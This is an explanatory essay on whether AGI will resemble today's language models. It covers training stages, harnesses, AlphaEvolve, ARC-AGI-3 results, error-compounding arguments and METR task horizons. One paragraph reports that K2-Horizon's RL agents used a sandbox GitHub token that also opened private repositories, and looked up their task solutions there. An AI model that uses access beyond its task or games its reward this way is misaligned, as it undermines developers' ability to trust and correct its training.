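# Will artificial general intelligence resemble today's language models, and how unfamiliar might it be?

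## What counts as resembling a language model

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, including long projects and tasks it has to learn as it goes. The most capable AI systems of 2026 have large language models (LLMs) at their core. These are neural networks that developers train first to predict the next piece of human text and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Researchers disagree about whether the first AGI will be an LLM, a larger system that contains one, or something that works on other principles.

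Whether artificial general intelligence resembles an LLM affects how unfamiliar it would be. An LLM gets most of its knowledge and its manner of expression from human writing, and much of what researchers know about the behaviour of general-purpose AI comes from studying LLMs. A system developed differently could have concepts, habits of reasoning or values less like those of humans, and experience with chatbots might then be a poor guide to it. Some of the disagreement about whether it will be "like an LLM" arises because people mean different things by the phrase.

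### How developers build a frontier system

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the companies with the strongest models seldom publish their full training procedure. The fullest accounts therefore come from developers of open models. Two especially detailed ones are *K2-Horizon* (2026), on six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Closed models probably go through similar stages, though outsiders cannot check the proportions.

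Both projects start from a transformer, the network architecture behind almost all LLMs. Software cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on the earlier ones. The network computes a query, a key and a value for each position, compares each query with the keys of the earlier positions, and adds up their values, weighted by how well the keys match. Another component then transforms each position separately. In the largest models, this is a "mixture of experts", hundreds of small subnetworks of which only a few run for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers and 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), of which about 49 billion are active for each token. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token.

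Pretraining sets the parameters, which begin as random numbers. The network reads text, and each update raises the probability it gives to the token that actually followed. In the notation of van Duijn and colleagues, training maximises

L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is a token, k is the number of preceding tokens in view and Θ stands for the parameters. This is a case of imitation learning, in which a learner comes to produce what a demonstrator would produce. The demonstrators here are the people who wrote the text. Nothing in the formula refers to truth or usefulness, so a muddled forum post and a correct proof count alike, token for token, if both survive the filtering of the data.

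DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, and the largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining data are synthetic, mostly text that other models generated or reworked. *Kimi K2* (2025), which describes an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cites the growing scarcity of high-quality human data as a reason for using synthetic data. After pretraining, the K2-Horizon team continued training with the same objective on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including records of AI agents at work, and increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000.

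A model at this stage continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Instruction training changes that by fine-tuning the model on example dialogues and worked solutions. The model is still learning by imitation, but from a smaller and more selective set of demonstrations. Many developers also use human feedback. People compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the LLM towards answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT and then for ChatGPT, which it released to the public in November 2022 (*From BERT to Frontier Agents*, 2026).

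Training on human feedback is already a form of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the learner makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever earned reward, whether or not any human has acted that way. The newer and heavier use of RL is on tasks that software can check, such as code that must pass tests or mathematics with a known answer. Both projects use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization. The model makes a group of attempts at one task, a verifier gives each attempt a score rᵢ, and the algorithm computes an advantage

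Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Updates then raise the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lower it for the rest. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, the standard deviation is zero and the K2-Horizon team discards the group. A model that never succeeds therefore learns nothing, which is one reason RL on hard tasks starts from a model that has already learned a lot by imitation.

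An accident in the K2-Horizon work illustrates the difference between the two kinds of learning. The team had put an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub into the sandboxes where its agents practised, and by oversight the token also opened the team's private repositories. Agents found the solutions to their tasks there without a demonstration, and an algorithm that uses only the final score cannot distinguish a looked-up solution from a worked-out one.

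For tasks that can't be checked automatically, DeepSeek has the model grade its own attempts against written criteria. The order of the stages also varies. DeepSeek fine-tuned a specialist for each domain, applied RL to it, and then trained a single model to match the specialists. The K2-Horizon team ran RL first, in five domains, then combined the parameters of the resulting models and did a final round of imitation. For the team's largest model, RL took 4.7 days and the fine-tuning took 8.6 days. Pretraining used most of the computing power.

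People use this model inside a harness, the software that builds its prompts, runs the tools it calls, stores its notes and keeps it going until the task ends. van Duijn and colleagues write this as agentic LLM = LLM + harness. But the two parts are not fully separable. Moonshot warns in its announcement of Kimi K3 that output may become highly unstable if the harness doesn't return the model's earlier reasoning to it, because K3 was trained with that history available (Kimi, 2026).

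### Five respects of resemblance

A future system could match this recipe in some of five respects and differ in others: network architecture, learning objective, source of data (human text), medium of reasoning (words), and the overall arrangement of model and harness. Today's systems already differ from the pure text predictors of a few years ago in at least two of these respects, since they also learn from reward and from synthetic data. Four hard cases show how a system can match in only some respects.

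| Case | Architecture | Objective | Data | Medium of reasoning | Overall system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained mostly by RL | Same | Mostly reward | Mostly its own attempts | Words, at least at first | Can be the same |
| Text model without attention | Different | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Diffusion text model | Usually a transformer | Imitation in another form | Same | Words, but not written in order | Can be the same |
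| Robot planner grown from a vision-language model | Same | Imitation, then reward | Human text and images, then its own trials | Words and code | Adds a body and separate movement policies |

The label "LLM" could mislead most when applied to an RL-heavy transformer. The model would have the same layers and chat window as before, but the source of its behaviour would have shifted from human writers to whatever the verifiers reward. How far it would drift from human text depends partly on how it is trained. Some RL methods penalise the model for departing from the starting model's output. *K2-Horizon* reports leaving that penalty out, so nothing in the RL objective keeps the model close to human text, although the final round of imitation presumably pulls it some way back. Whether such a model would keep reasoning in readable language is a separate dispute.

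Removing attention changes much less of what a user or a safety researcher would care about. Language models without it existed before the transformer. These were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward. Part of that idea has come back. *Kimi Linear*, on an earlier Moonshot design, describes a network with three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for every layer of full attention. A Delta Attention layer updates a compact memory instead of looking back over every earlier token. The developers claim that the mixture matches or beats full attention at the same scale, and Kimi K3 has a similar three-to-one pattern, according to a summary of *Kimi K3*. No frontier model among these removes attention entirely. One that did would still imitate the same text, so it seems odd to call it a different kind of mind. Architecture does affect how much performance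 a given amount of computing power produces. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that a well-known 2020 study of scaling found different curves for recurrent networks and transformers.

A diffusion text model starts from a sequence of masked or scrambled tokens and restores many of them at once over several passes, whereas an ordinary LLM writes from left to right. It is still trained to produce human text. *K2-Horizon* describes small add-ons, trained from each finished model, that let the model produce text up to 2.2 times faster without loss of quality, so diffusion there only speeds up an ordinary LLM. A model that learned by diffusion from the beginning would be more interesting because its half-finished drafts would not read as a line of argument the way a written chain of reasoning does.

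The robot is harder to classify. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes a planner that began as Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model that accepts images and text. The planner receives an instruction, the robot's state and camera pictures, reasons in words, and writes Python code that calls separate, fixed movement policies. It was trained on 45 task instances using reinforcement learning alone, with 128 practice episodes per round and no demonstrations. The planner therefore resembles an LLM in almost every respect except its surroundings, but other networks produce the movements. A robot model that outputs motor commands directly could omit the verbal step, and it would then resemble an LLM mostly in its architecture and in whatever it kept from pretraining.

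How unfamiliar a system would be seems to depend much more on its objective, its data and the medium it reasons in than on the type of network.

### Four claims about the route to AGI

People who argue over whether "LLMs will reach AGI" may be defending or attacking any of these:

1. A larger model of today's kind will reach AGI.
2. A transformer will reach it, given other data or another training objective.
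3. A system that contains an LLM will reach it, with other components supplying what the LLM lacks.
4. None of these will, and AGI needs a different kind of learning algorithm.

Evidence rarely bears equally on every sense in which AGI might resemble a language model. If pretraining on more text stopped improving models, that would count against AGI being purely a larger model, but the other routes would remain open. A transformer trained only on video and robot movements might reach AGI without containing a language model. The claim that AGI will contain an LLM is easier to satisfy than the claim that it will be a larger LLM in an ordinary harness, because any system that fits the second claim also fits the first. It is also less informative, because the LLM could do most of the thinking or merely handle conversation.

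Loose use of the term "LLM" adds to the confusion. Van Duijn and colleagues explicitly use it for any large transformer-based model that handles language, code, images, tool commands or other relevant kinds of data. By that definition, many transformers trained differently from today's language models would still be LLMs, so someone who predicts such a system may seem to be predicting little change.

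Byrnes rejects all three routes through LLMs. He does not expect multimodal data, RL on checkable tasks, better harnesses or anything else to take LLMs to superintelligence. He expects it to come from a different paradigm, which he calls brain-like AGI. He states this belief in *Foom & Doom 1* without defending it, and he acknowledges that he could be wrong. His criticism of the other side is useful even to readers who do not share his belief. He guesses that over 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. He observes that many of them, when asked, grant that algorithms and training may change substantially on the way, but answer every other question as if no such change were coming. In terms of the list above, they accept that AGI could use a different learning algorithm but reason as if it will be a larger model.

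### How the definition of AGI moves the answer

For Byrnes, an AGI, or a group of them, must be able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention. He compares today's AI to an imagined humanity that could do parts of the work of running a company but needed angels to step in repeatedly to assign tasks and keep the project on track.

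A much lower bar would be the ability to solve any problem that a capable person could solve on paper, given a fully stated question and working that fits on the page. LLMs have made a lot of progress by that measure. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, near the estimated level of human experts. OpenAI's o1 reached 91.8% at the end of 2024, which effectively saturated the exam, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents*. MMLU covers only a sample of the problems that can be solved on paper, and *K2-Horizon* still lists expert-level science as its largest model's main gap. Even so, anyone who sets the bar here should expect the first AGI to be an LLM, and could reasonably consider the question nearly settled.

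Unlike any exam, the company test requires years of continuous work, learning a particular market and its people, and noticing unprompted that the plan has gone wrong. Public demonstrations are far shorter. In one impressive example, Kimi reports that K3 designed and verified a small chip in a single autonomous run of 48 hours. In the same announcement, Kimi cautions that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. Much of the dispute between the two camps is about whether more of the same training is enough to produce longer runs, or whether they need some form of lasting learning that LLMs lack.

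Both camps could be right about the same history if they use different tests for AGI. Byrnes doubts that LLM agents will discover the next paradigm almost by themselves. If they did, the first AGI by the paper test would be a language model, but the first by the company test could be the quite different system it helped to invent.

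## Language models as one part of a larger system

A prediction that AGI will contain an LLM leaves open how much of the work the LLM would do. To help settle that, we can ask which component sets the goal, which selects the system's final action, and which stores what the system newly learns. If the language model does all three, studying it is a good way to study the system. The model's habits reveal less about the system when other components do more of these jobs.

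### Chatbots and coding agents

A plain chatbot consists almost entirely of a language model. The user supplies the goal, within limits that the developer set through training and standing instructions. The model selects the action, because the only action available is producing the next piece of text. What the model learns during a conversation lasts only until the conversation ends. It can pick up an unfamiliar notation from a few examples, but *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that nothing transfers that knowledge into its parameters. The essay compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but cannot form new ones.

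A coding agent with memory is a more mixed case. If a user asks it to fix a bug, the model works out the intermediate goals, such as reproducing the error and finding the faulty file. The model also picks each command, although the harness may block some or ask the user to approve them. The harness saves what the agent learns as text notes and places them in the prompt next time. A person can read those notes, edit them or give them to a different model, which is much harder to do with knowledge in the parameters. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* likens such a system to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

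The notes have to fit in the prompt along with everything else. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens hold at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots. Ten million hold about six hours, and ten billion about eight months. If text and audio alone can capture the work, around 40 million tokens might hold several months of it. Until prompts get that long, an agent depends heavily on what it writes down. *When Memories Get Good* proposes training that rewards a model for writing useful notes and understanding them later, and penalizes long notes. The proposal is untested, and it could push models towards dense notes that people would struggle to read.

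Developers can also divide the learning between the model's parameters and its prompt. *Learning, Fast and Slow* treats the parameters as "slow" weights and the text in the prompt as "fast" weights, and improves both. On reasoning tasks, this combination needed as little as a third as many samples as reinforcement learning on the parameters alone, and training erased less of what the model had already learned.

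Byrnes doubts that notes can amount to real learning. In the discussion of his 2026 essay *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines an LLM whose training data contains nothing about linear algebra. It is given several textbooks on the subject in its prompt and asked questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, because each concept in the books rests on others that the model also lacks, and it has only a fixed number of layers in which to build them up before it outputs a token. Any notes it writes to itself are more text that it must make sense of from scratch on the next pass. A human student's brain would change as she read, so she would understand her notes better over time.

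One commenter replies that a model could write explanations suited to its own early layers, and that RL could teach it to do this, though inefficiently. The commenter also doubts that automating AI research would require learning anything as deep as a new branch of mathematics. Notes clearly help with local facts, such as which test in a project tends to fail, but nobody has tested whether a model can learn a new set of concepts from them.

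### How a propose-and-check system works

In a propose-and-check system, an LLM generates candidates and a separate program determines which of them survive. A prominent example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind built to discover algorithms and mathematical constructions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describe its operation, which goes roughly like this:

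1. A person writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, a piece of code that scores any candidate. AlphaEvolve cannot change the evaluator.
2. The software draws earlier programs from a database and puts them into prompts for one or more LLMs.
3. The LLMs write modified versions of those programs.
4. The software compiles and runs each new version, and the evaluator scores it.
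5. The highest-ranked correct programs go back into the database, and the cycle repeats. The ranking also preserves some variety, for instance in the length and complexity of programs, so that near-copies of one good solution do not take over.

Evolutionary search is much older than LLMs, but LLMs improve it by making better mutations. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) contrasts random character flips with an LLM's edits, which follow the code's syntax and draw on the logic of the parent programs and the user's advice. Starting from working code also helps, because LLMs improve a validated program more reliably than they write a good one from scratch, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026).

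The method suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to score. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies a similar method to one such problem, filling a grid with as many ones as possible without creating a forbidden pattern. A computer can check a finished grid mechanically, but nobody knows a general way to find the best one.

A person sets AlphaEvolve's goal by writing the evaluator. The evaluator and the ranking rule select the output, and the database of programs stores what the system learns. AlphaEvolve does not train its LLMs on the target problem, so their parameters stay the same throughout. Some related systems do adapt their models' parameters to the problem, such as TTT-Discover, which the Zarankiewicz paper mentions. An engineer could presumably replace AlphaEvolve's LLM halfway through a run and keep everything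 the system had discovered.

### Why the typical output stops mattering

Suppose that 1% of a model's proposals are right, that the checker never makes a mistake and that the tries are independent. The chance that 500 tries all fail is 0.99^500, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993.

The system as a whole solves the problem 99.3% of the time, even though 99 out of 100 of the model's answers are wrong, because the checker chooses which answer to keep. The model's typical output therefore doesn't describe the system, and someone who sampled only that output might reasonably conclude that the model was no use for the problem.

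This applies to style as much as to accuracy. If one proposal in a hundred uses an approach that no human mathematician would have considered, and that proposal scores best, the system will return it. Training on human text still affects which ideas the model is likely to propose, but has little influence on which one the system selects. A system containing a very human-sounding LLM could therefore produce quite unfamiliar results.

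The arithmetic depends heavily on its assumptions. Suppose the model succeeds on 2% of tries for half the problems and never succeeds on the other half. Its average is still 1%, but 500 tries solve only about half the problems. Or suppose the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad proposals. Then 500 tries produce about five right answers and about five wrong ones that pass the check, and the system has no way to distinguish them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* warns of a similar problem in AlphaEvolve, where scores can rise gradually by chance without real progress. On the other hand, AlphaEvolve benefits from tries that are not independent, since later proposals build on earlier successes.

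*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) finds that a shortage of good ideas can also be the bottleneck for the search in broader scientific fields, and adds a research stage before the coding stage to supply better ones. Many goals also lack a practical evaluator. The market eventually shows whether a business plan works, but this takes years, and 500 versions of the same company can't be tested side by side. Propose-and-check is therefore better evidence of how AI will do mathematics and programming than of how it would pass Byrnes's company test.

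### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A harness can greatly change a model's performance even if it contains no checker. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the aim by playing. Humans can solve all the games. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

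The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses long conversations. The scores at each setting for how much the model reasons were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
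|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline figures come from different settings. At maximum effort, the gap between the harnesses is about 36 points. Extra reasoning generally helped under the Standard harness, apart from the odd result at low effort, but made almost no difference under the Provider Adapter. In runs where both harnesses led to a solution, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens. A likely explanation is that the model had to keep repeating earlier reasoning under the Standard harness.

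The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is only half right. The same model ran under both harnesses, so the harness does explain the difference between the scores. But the Provider Adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, supplies no game solver, planner or checker. The model still worked out the aim of each game and chose every move, and the main change was how much of its earlier thinking it could reuse. One could equally say that the Standard harness takes away something the model normally has. Kimi K3, which can become unstable without its earlier reasoning, may be a similar case. ARC Prize plans to report both scores, because one compares models under equal conditions and the other measures a model with the tools its developer designed for it. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

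Neither score shows that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize does not claim that it is, and The Next Web quotes its co-founder Mike Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most work. The scores also don't show lasting learning, because a model can do well by keeping track of one game at a time without any change to its parameters.

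The results do count against the idea that LLM-based systems always need much more trial and error than people in an unfamiliar setting. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions taken by those who finished each level. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient than AI in this way. In a statement on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize representative Greg Kamradt describes the result as effectively human parity on the benchmark.

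In a third arrangement, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what had happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, but the model had made many of the tools itself.

### An LLM with the missing parts added

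Results like these encourage the view that AGI will be an LLM with a few parts added, such as a lasting memory, a checker or a better world model. A world model predicts how a situation will develop, including after the system acts. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen Team, calls world models a "crucial missing piece" for general agents and criticizes research on LLM agents for concentrating almost entirely on choosing actions.

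The Qwen Team tried two ways of supplying it. In one, a separate model simulated software environments for an agent to practise in. In the other, the agent's own model first learned to predict how such environments respond. Both improved agents' scores on several benchmarks. However, the new part was itself a language model, trained on more than 10 million records of agents interacting with software. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites a 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues that any agent able to generalise across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a world model. If so, a capable enough agent would already contain a world model, and developers might never need to add one separately.

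Another argument for the view comes from comparing LLMs with the brain. A commenter on Byrnes's work, who has modelled the basal ganglia (structures beneath the cortex that help to select actions), suggests that the cortex does roughly the same thing as a transformer, because both build a huge predictive model of the world. LLMs have no equivalent of the areas below the cortex. The commenter therefore expects the main differences between LLMs and people to come from those areas, and AGI to be an LLM with some extra components.

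Byrnes rejects this kind of proposal. In a reply in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, he says that the cortex is the "secret sauce" and that the brain's other components will not make up for what LLMs lack. He thinks those components are either irrelevant to LLMs or already familiar to AI developers. Developers already know about feedback loops and learning from reward prediction errors, for example, and use them wherever they help. In his view, LLMs are missing the core learning algorithm.

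Byrnes's main evidence is how much the cortex achieves with a simple design. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from a random state and consists of about 100 million repeating units. The same design has enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets. The instructions for building the cortex and the rest of the body have to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes. Byrnes adds that no existing theory of the cortex can be complete, because if one were, someone could turn it into a simulation with human abilities.

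This makes a good case that something remains to be discovered about the cortex, but a weaker one that the discovery will look nothing like a transformer, because it is hard to be sure how different the cortex is from a transformer if nobody knows how it works. The line between the cortex and the rest of the brain is also less sharp than the comparison suggests. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* reports that Byrnes includes the hippocampus, the cerebellum and the striatum in the brain's "learning subsystem", along with the neocortex. The striatum is part of the basal ganglia, so Byrnes counts some of what the commenter would add to an LLM as part of the learning machinery.

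Even if Byrnes is right about the algorithm, LLMs might still be part of a larger system. Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a new kind of AI will be weak at first, and that developers may well combine it with LLMs to get useful results sooner. Byrnes doubts that imitation would help such a system. He imagines a module in Alice's brain that makes her repeat whatever Bob says in the same context, and expects it to hinder her understanding. He grants that being able to predict what Bob would say is useful to her, but says that is a different ability. The commenter answers that developers only need to find some way to exploit human data, whether or not the brain's algorithm could use it directly.

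The commenter seems right about that much. A new kind of learner could consult an LLM as a person consults a library, without copying its way of speaking or thinking. The LLM would then set no goals, choose no actions and store nothing new, so the AGI would contain a language model only in the weakest sense.

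## Arguments that language models will not become general on their own

An LLM's share of the work in the first AGI will depend partly on how much it could do without the other components. Several researchers think it could never do enough to become general on its own. In each of the four arguments below, the LLM would still lack something necessary even with a harness and more training of the current kind.

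### Errors accumulate

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. His best-known objection to LLMs is that they are autoregressive, which means each new token depends on the tokens already written, including any mistakes.

1. An LLM produces a long piece of work step by step, and each step goes wrong with some probability e.
2. Errors are independent of one another, and no later step repairs an earlier one.
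3. The chance that all n steps go right is therefore (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows.
4. An AGI must complete very long tasks, so an autoregressive LLM cannot be an AGI.

If e is 0.001, the model completes a 1,000-step task about 37% of the time and a 5,000-step task less than 1% of the time. Halving the error rate only doubles the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. LeCun was still saying that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

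The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the second premise. LeCun has himself called independence a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, points out. A coding agent that runs its tests, sees one fail and fixes the bug has made an error that does not count against the final result. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which a system can leave the right track and return to it. If it leaves with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, it spends a share

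r / (e + r)

of its time on track in the long run. With e = 0.001 and r = 0.1, that share is 99%, however long the task. Miranda presents this as a comparison to run on real systems and does not report a result.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes a different assumption, that every token is equally likely to be wrong. Grammar and context almost determine most tokens, and errors concentrate in the few key tokens where the text could go several ways. If 20 tokens out of 1,000 are key and each is wrong 1% of the time, while each of the others is wrong once in 100,000 times, the whole text is correct about 81% of the time.

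Other researchers have developed LeCun's side of the argument. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes how errors left in the context could make later errors more likely. The failure rate at step t would then be q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the initial failure rate and c is the strength of the effect. Reliability would fall faster than under LeCun's formula, but the paper offers its own formula as an intuition and does not fit it to data. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a more formal treatment, but it assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, which is the point in dispute.

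Repair only partly answers the argument, because some errors are permanent. An agent may delete the only copy of a file, or work for days from a wrong assumption without encountering any evidence against it. If one error in ten is permanent and e is still 0.001, success over 1,000 steps rises to about 90%, but over 10,000 steps it falls back to 37%. The length of task an agent can reliably complete therefore depends on how often it makes permanent errors.

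### What METR's task lengths show

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In January, METR (2026) reported a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In November, METR updated its measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

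A rise from 3.5 minutes to about 40 hours is nearly 700-fold, although the task suites differ. This rise is consistent with LeCun's formula only if the rate of unrepaired errors, per minute of human work, has also fallen by a factor of several hundred in under four years. The formula gives the error rate required for a task of any length but sets no maximum length, and the error rate has fallen quickly so far.

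Researchers have also looked for accumulating error in how success rates fall as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. If so, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the task length a model can complete 80% of the time should be about a third of the length it can complete 50% of the time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had found a larger gap, with the 80% length four to six times shorter than the 50% length.

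Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fits the success rate with a more flexible curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here t is the length of the task, s sets the scale, and k determines how the risk of failure changes as the task goes on. The risk is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI agents and are about 0.37 for people. On a task eight times as long as the 50% horizon, a constant risk would give a success rate of 0.4%. The fitted curves give about 9% for an AI agent and 22% for a person with the same horizon.

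*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the risk of failure can appear to fall as tasks get longer even if it is constant on every task, so a falling risk does not prove that an agent recovers from its mistakes. For example, suppose a test has equal numbers of two kinds of task. On one kind, the chance of success halves with every hour of length, and on the other it halves every ten hours. The average success rate is about 72% at one hour. A single constant risk would then predict 26% at four hours, but the true average is 41%, because most of the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

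Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao compares the chance that one attempt succeeds with the chance that two attempts both succeed. For five frontier models on METR's older task suite, the result counts against a constant or falling risk, even when the attempts come from different batches. This result rests on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, and on the newer suite it depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao adds that a rising risk is only one explanation, because the time a person needs may be a rough measure of how hard a task is for an AI.

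Zhao also cites what seems to be stronger evidence from Nguyen and Fithian. They found that in 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a METR task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. If random mistakes caused most failures, a model would more often fail a task on one attempt and succeed on another. Particular models seem unable to do particular tasks, which suggests missing skills more than bad luck.

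These results don't establish how reliable the models are on work that must almost always succeed. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well, but differ by a factor of 20 on the length of task that a model can complete 99% of the time. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. By OpenAI's own figures, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 13% in March. That is much lower than a 50% horizon of a working week would suggest. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work is widening.

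METR's original paper suggests a likely reason for the difference, which is that agents can only fix errors they detect. METR researchers read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting to their mistakes, but that agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information.

### Imitation stops at what people already know

Byrnes's main objection is about where an LLM's abilities come from, and it would apply even to a model that never slipped.

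1. An LLM gets its abilities mainly by imitating what people have written.
2. Imitation provides what people already know, together with things fairly close to it.
3. An AGI must be able to keep adding to knowledge, with each new idea building on earlier new ideas.
4. An LLM therefore cannot be an AGI.

In an interview in early 2026, Byrnes illustrated this with a thought experiment. Humanity started with very little a few thousand years ago and invented science, technology and the world economy without any training data from outside. He doubts that millions of LLMs, sealed in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore and no new data, would build up knowledge in the same open-ended way.

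He interprets "fairly close" broadly. He counts solving a new mathematical olympiad problem as success close to the training data, even though the problems are supposed to be original, because people have published tens of thousands of them and a limited set of techniques solves nearly all. As an example of something far from the training data, he imagines spending a year inventing a strange programming language and keeping it off the internet. He guesses that he would be better at using it than a coding agent, though he says he isn't certain.

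This broad reading makes the argument harder to refute but also weakens it. If a problem counts as familiar whenever some combination of known techniques solves it, a large part of human research is familiar. An LLM that could do all of that research would be close to AGI by most definitions, even if it could never have invented mathematics from nothing.

A model that imitates people can also outperform them in one limited way. If five people each answer a question correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority answer is right about 84% of the time. A model that has learned from all five and gives the most common answer would therefore be more accurate than any one of them, but it would not produce an idea that none of them had.

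The usual reply is that models can also learn through reinforcement learning on problems that software can check. A proof checker, for example, will reward a correct proof even if nobody has written it before. In 2026, mathematics became the main test of this reply.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level math problems with definite answers, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). This is strong evidence that language models aren't limited to the level of an ordinary mathematician. But the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so the result doesn't show a model going beyond human knowledge.

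The claims of new mathematics would show that, if they hold up. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). They include work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and on a case of the Hodge conjecture, according to The Next Web. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This is very good evidence that a proof is valid, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem it is meant to express. The manuscripts without Lean proofs are unverified, and OpenAI warns that they could contain errors. The same model is behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. That claim also needs independent confirmation. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the work came from the LLM, from additional search,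 or from the people who chose the problems.

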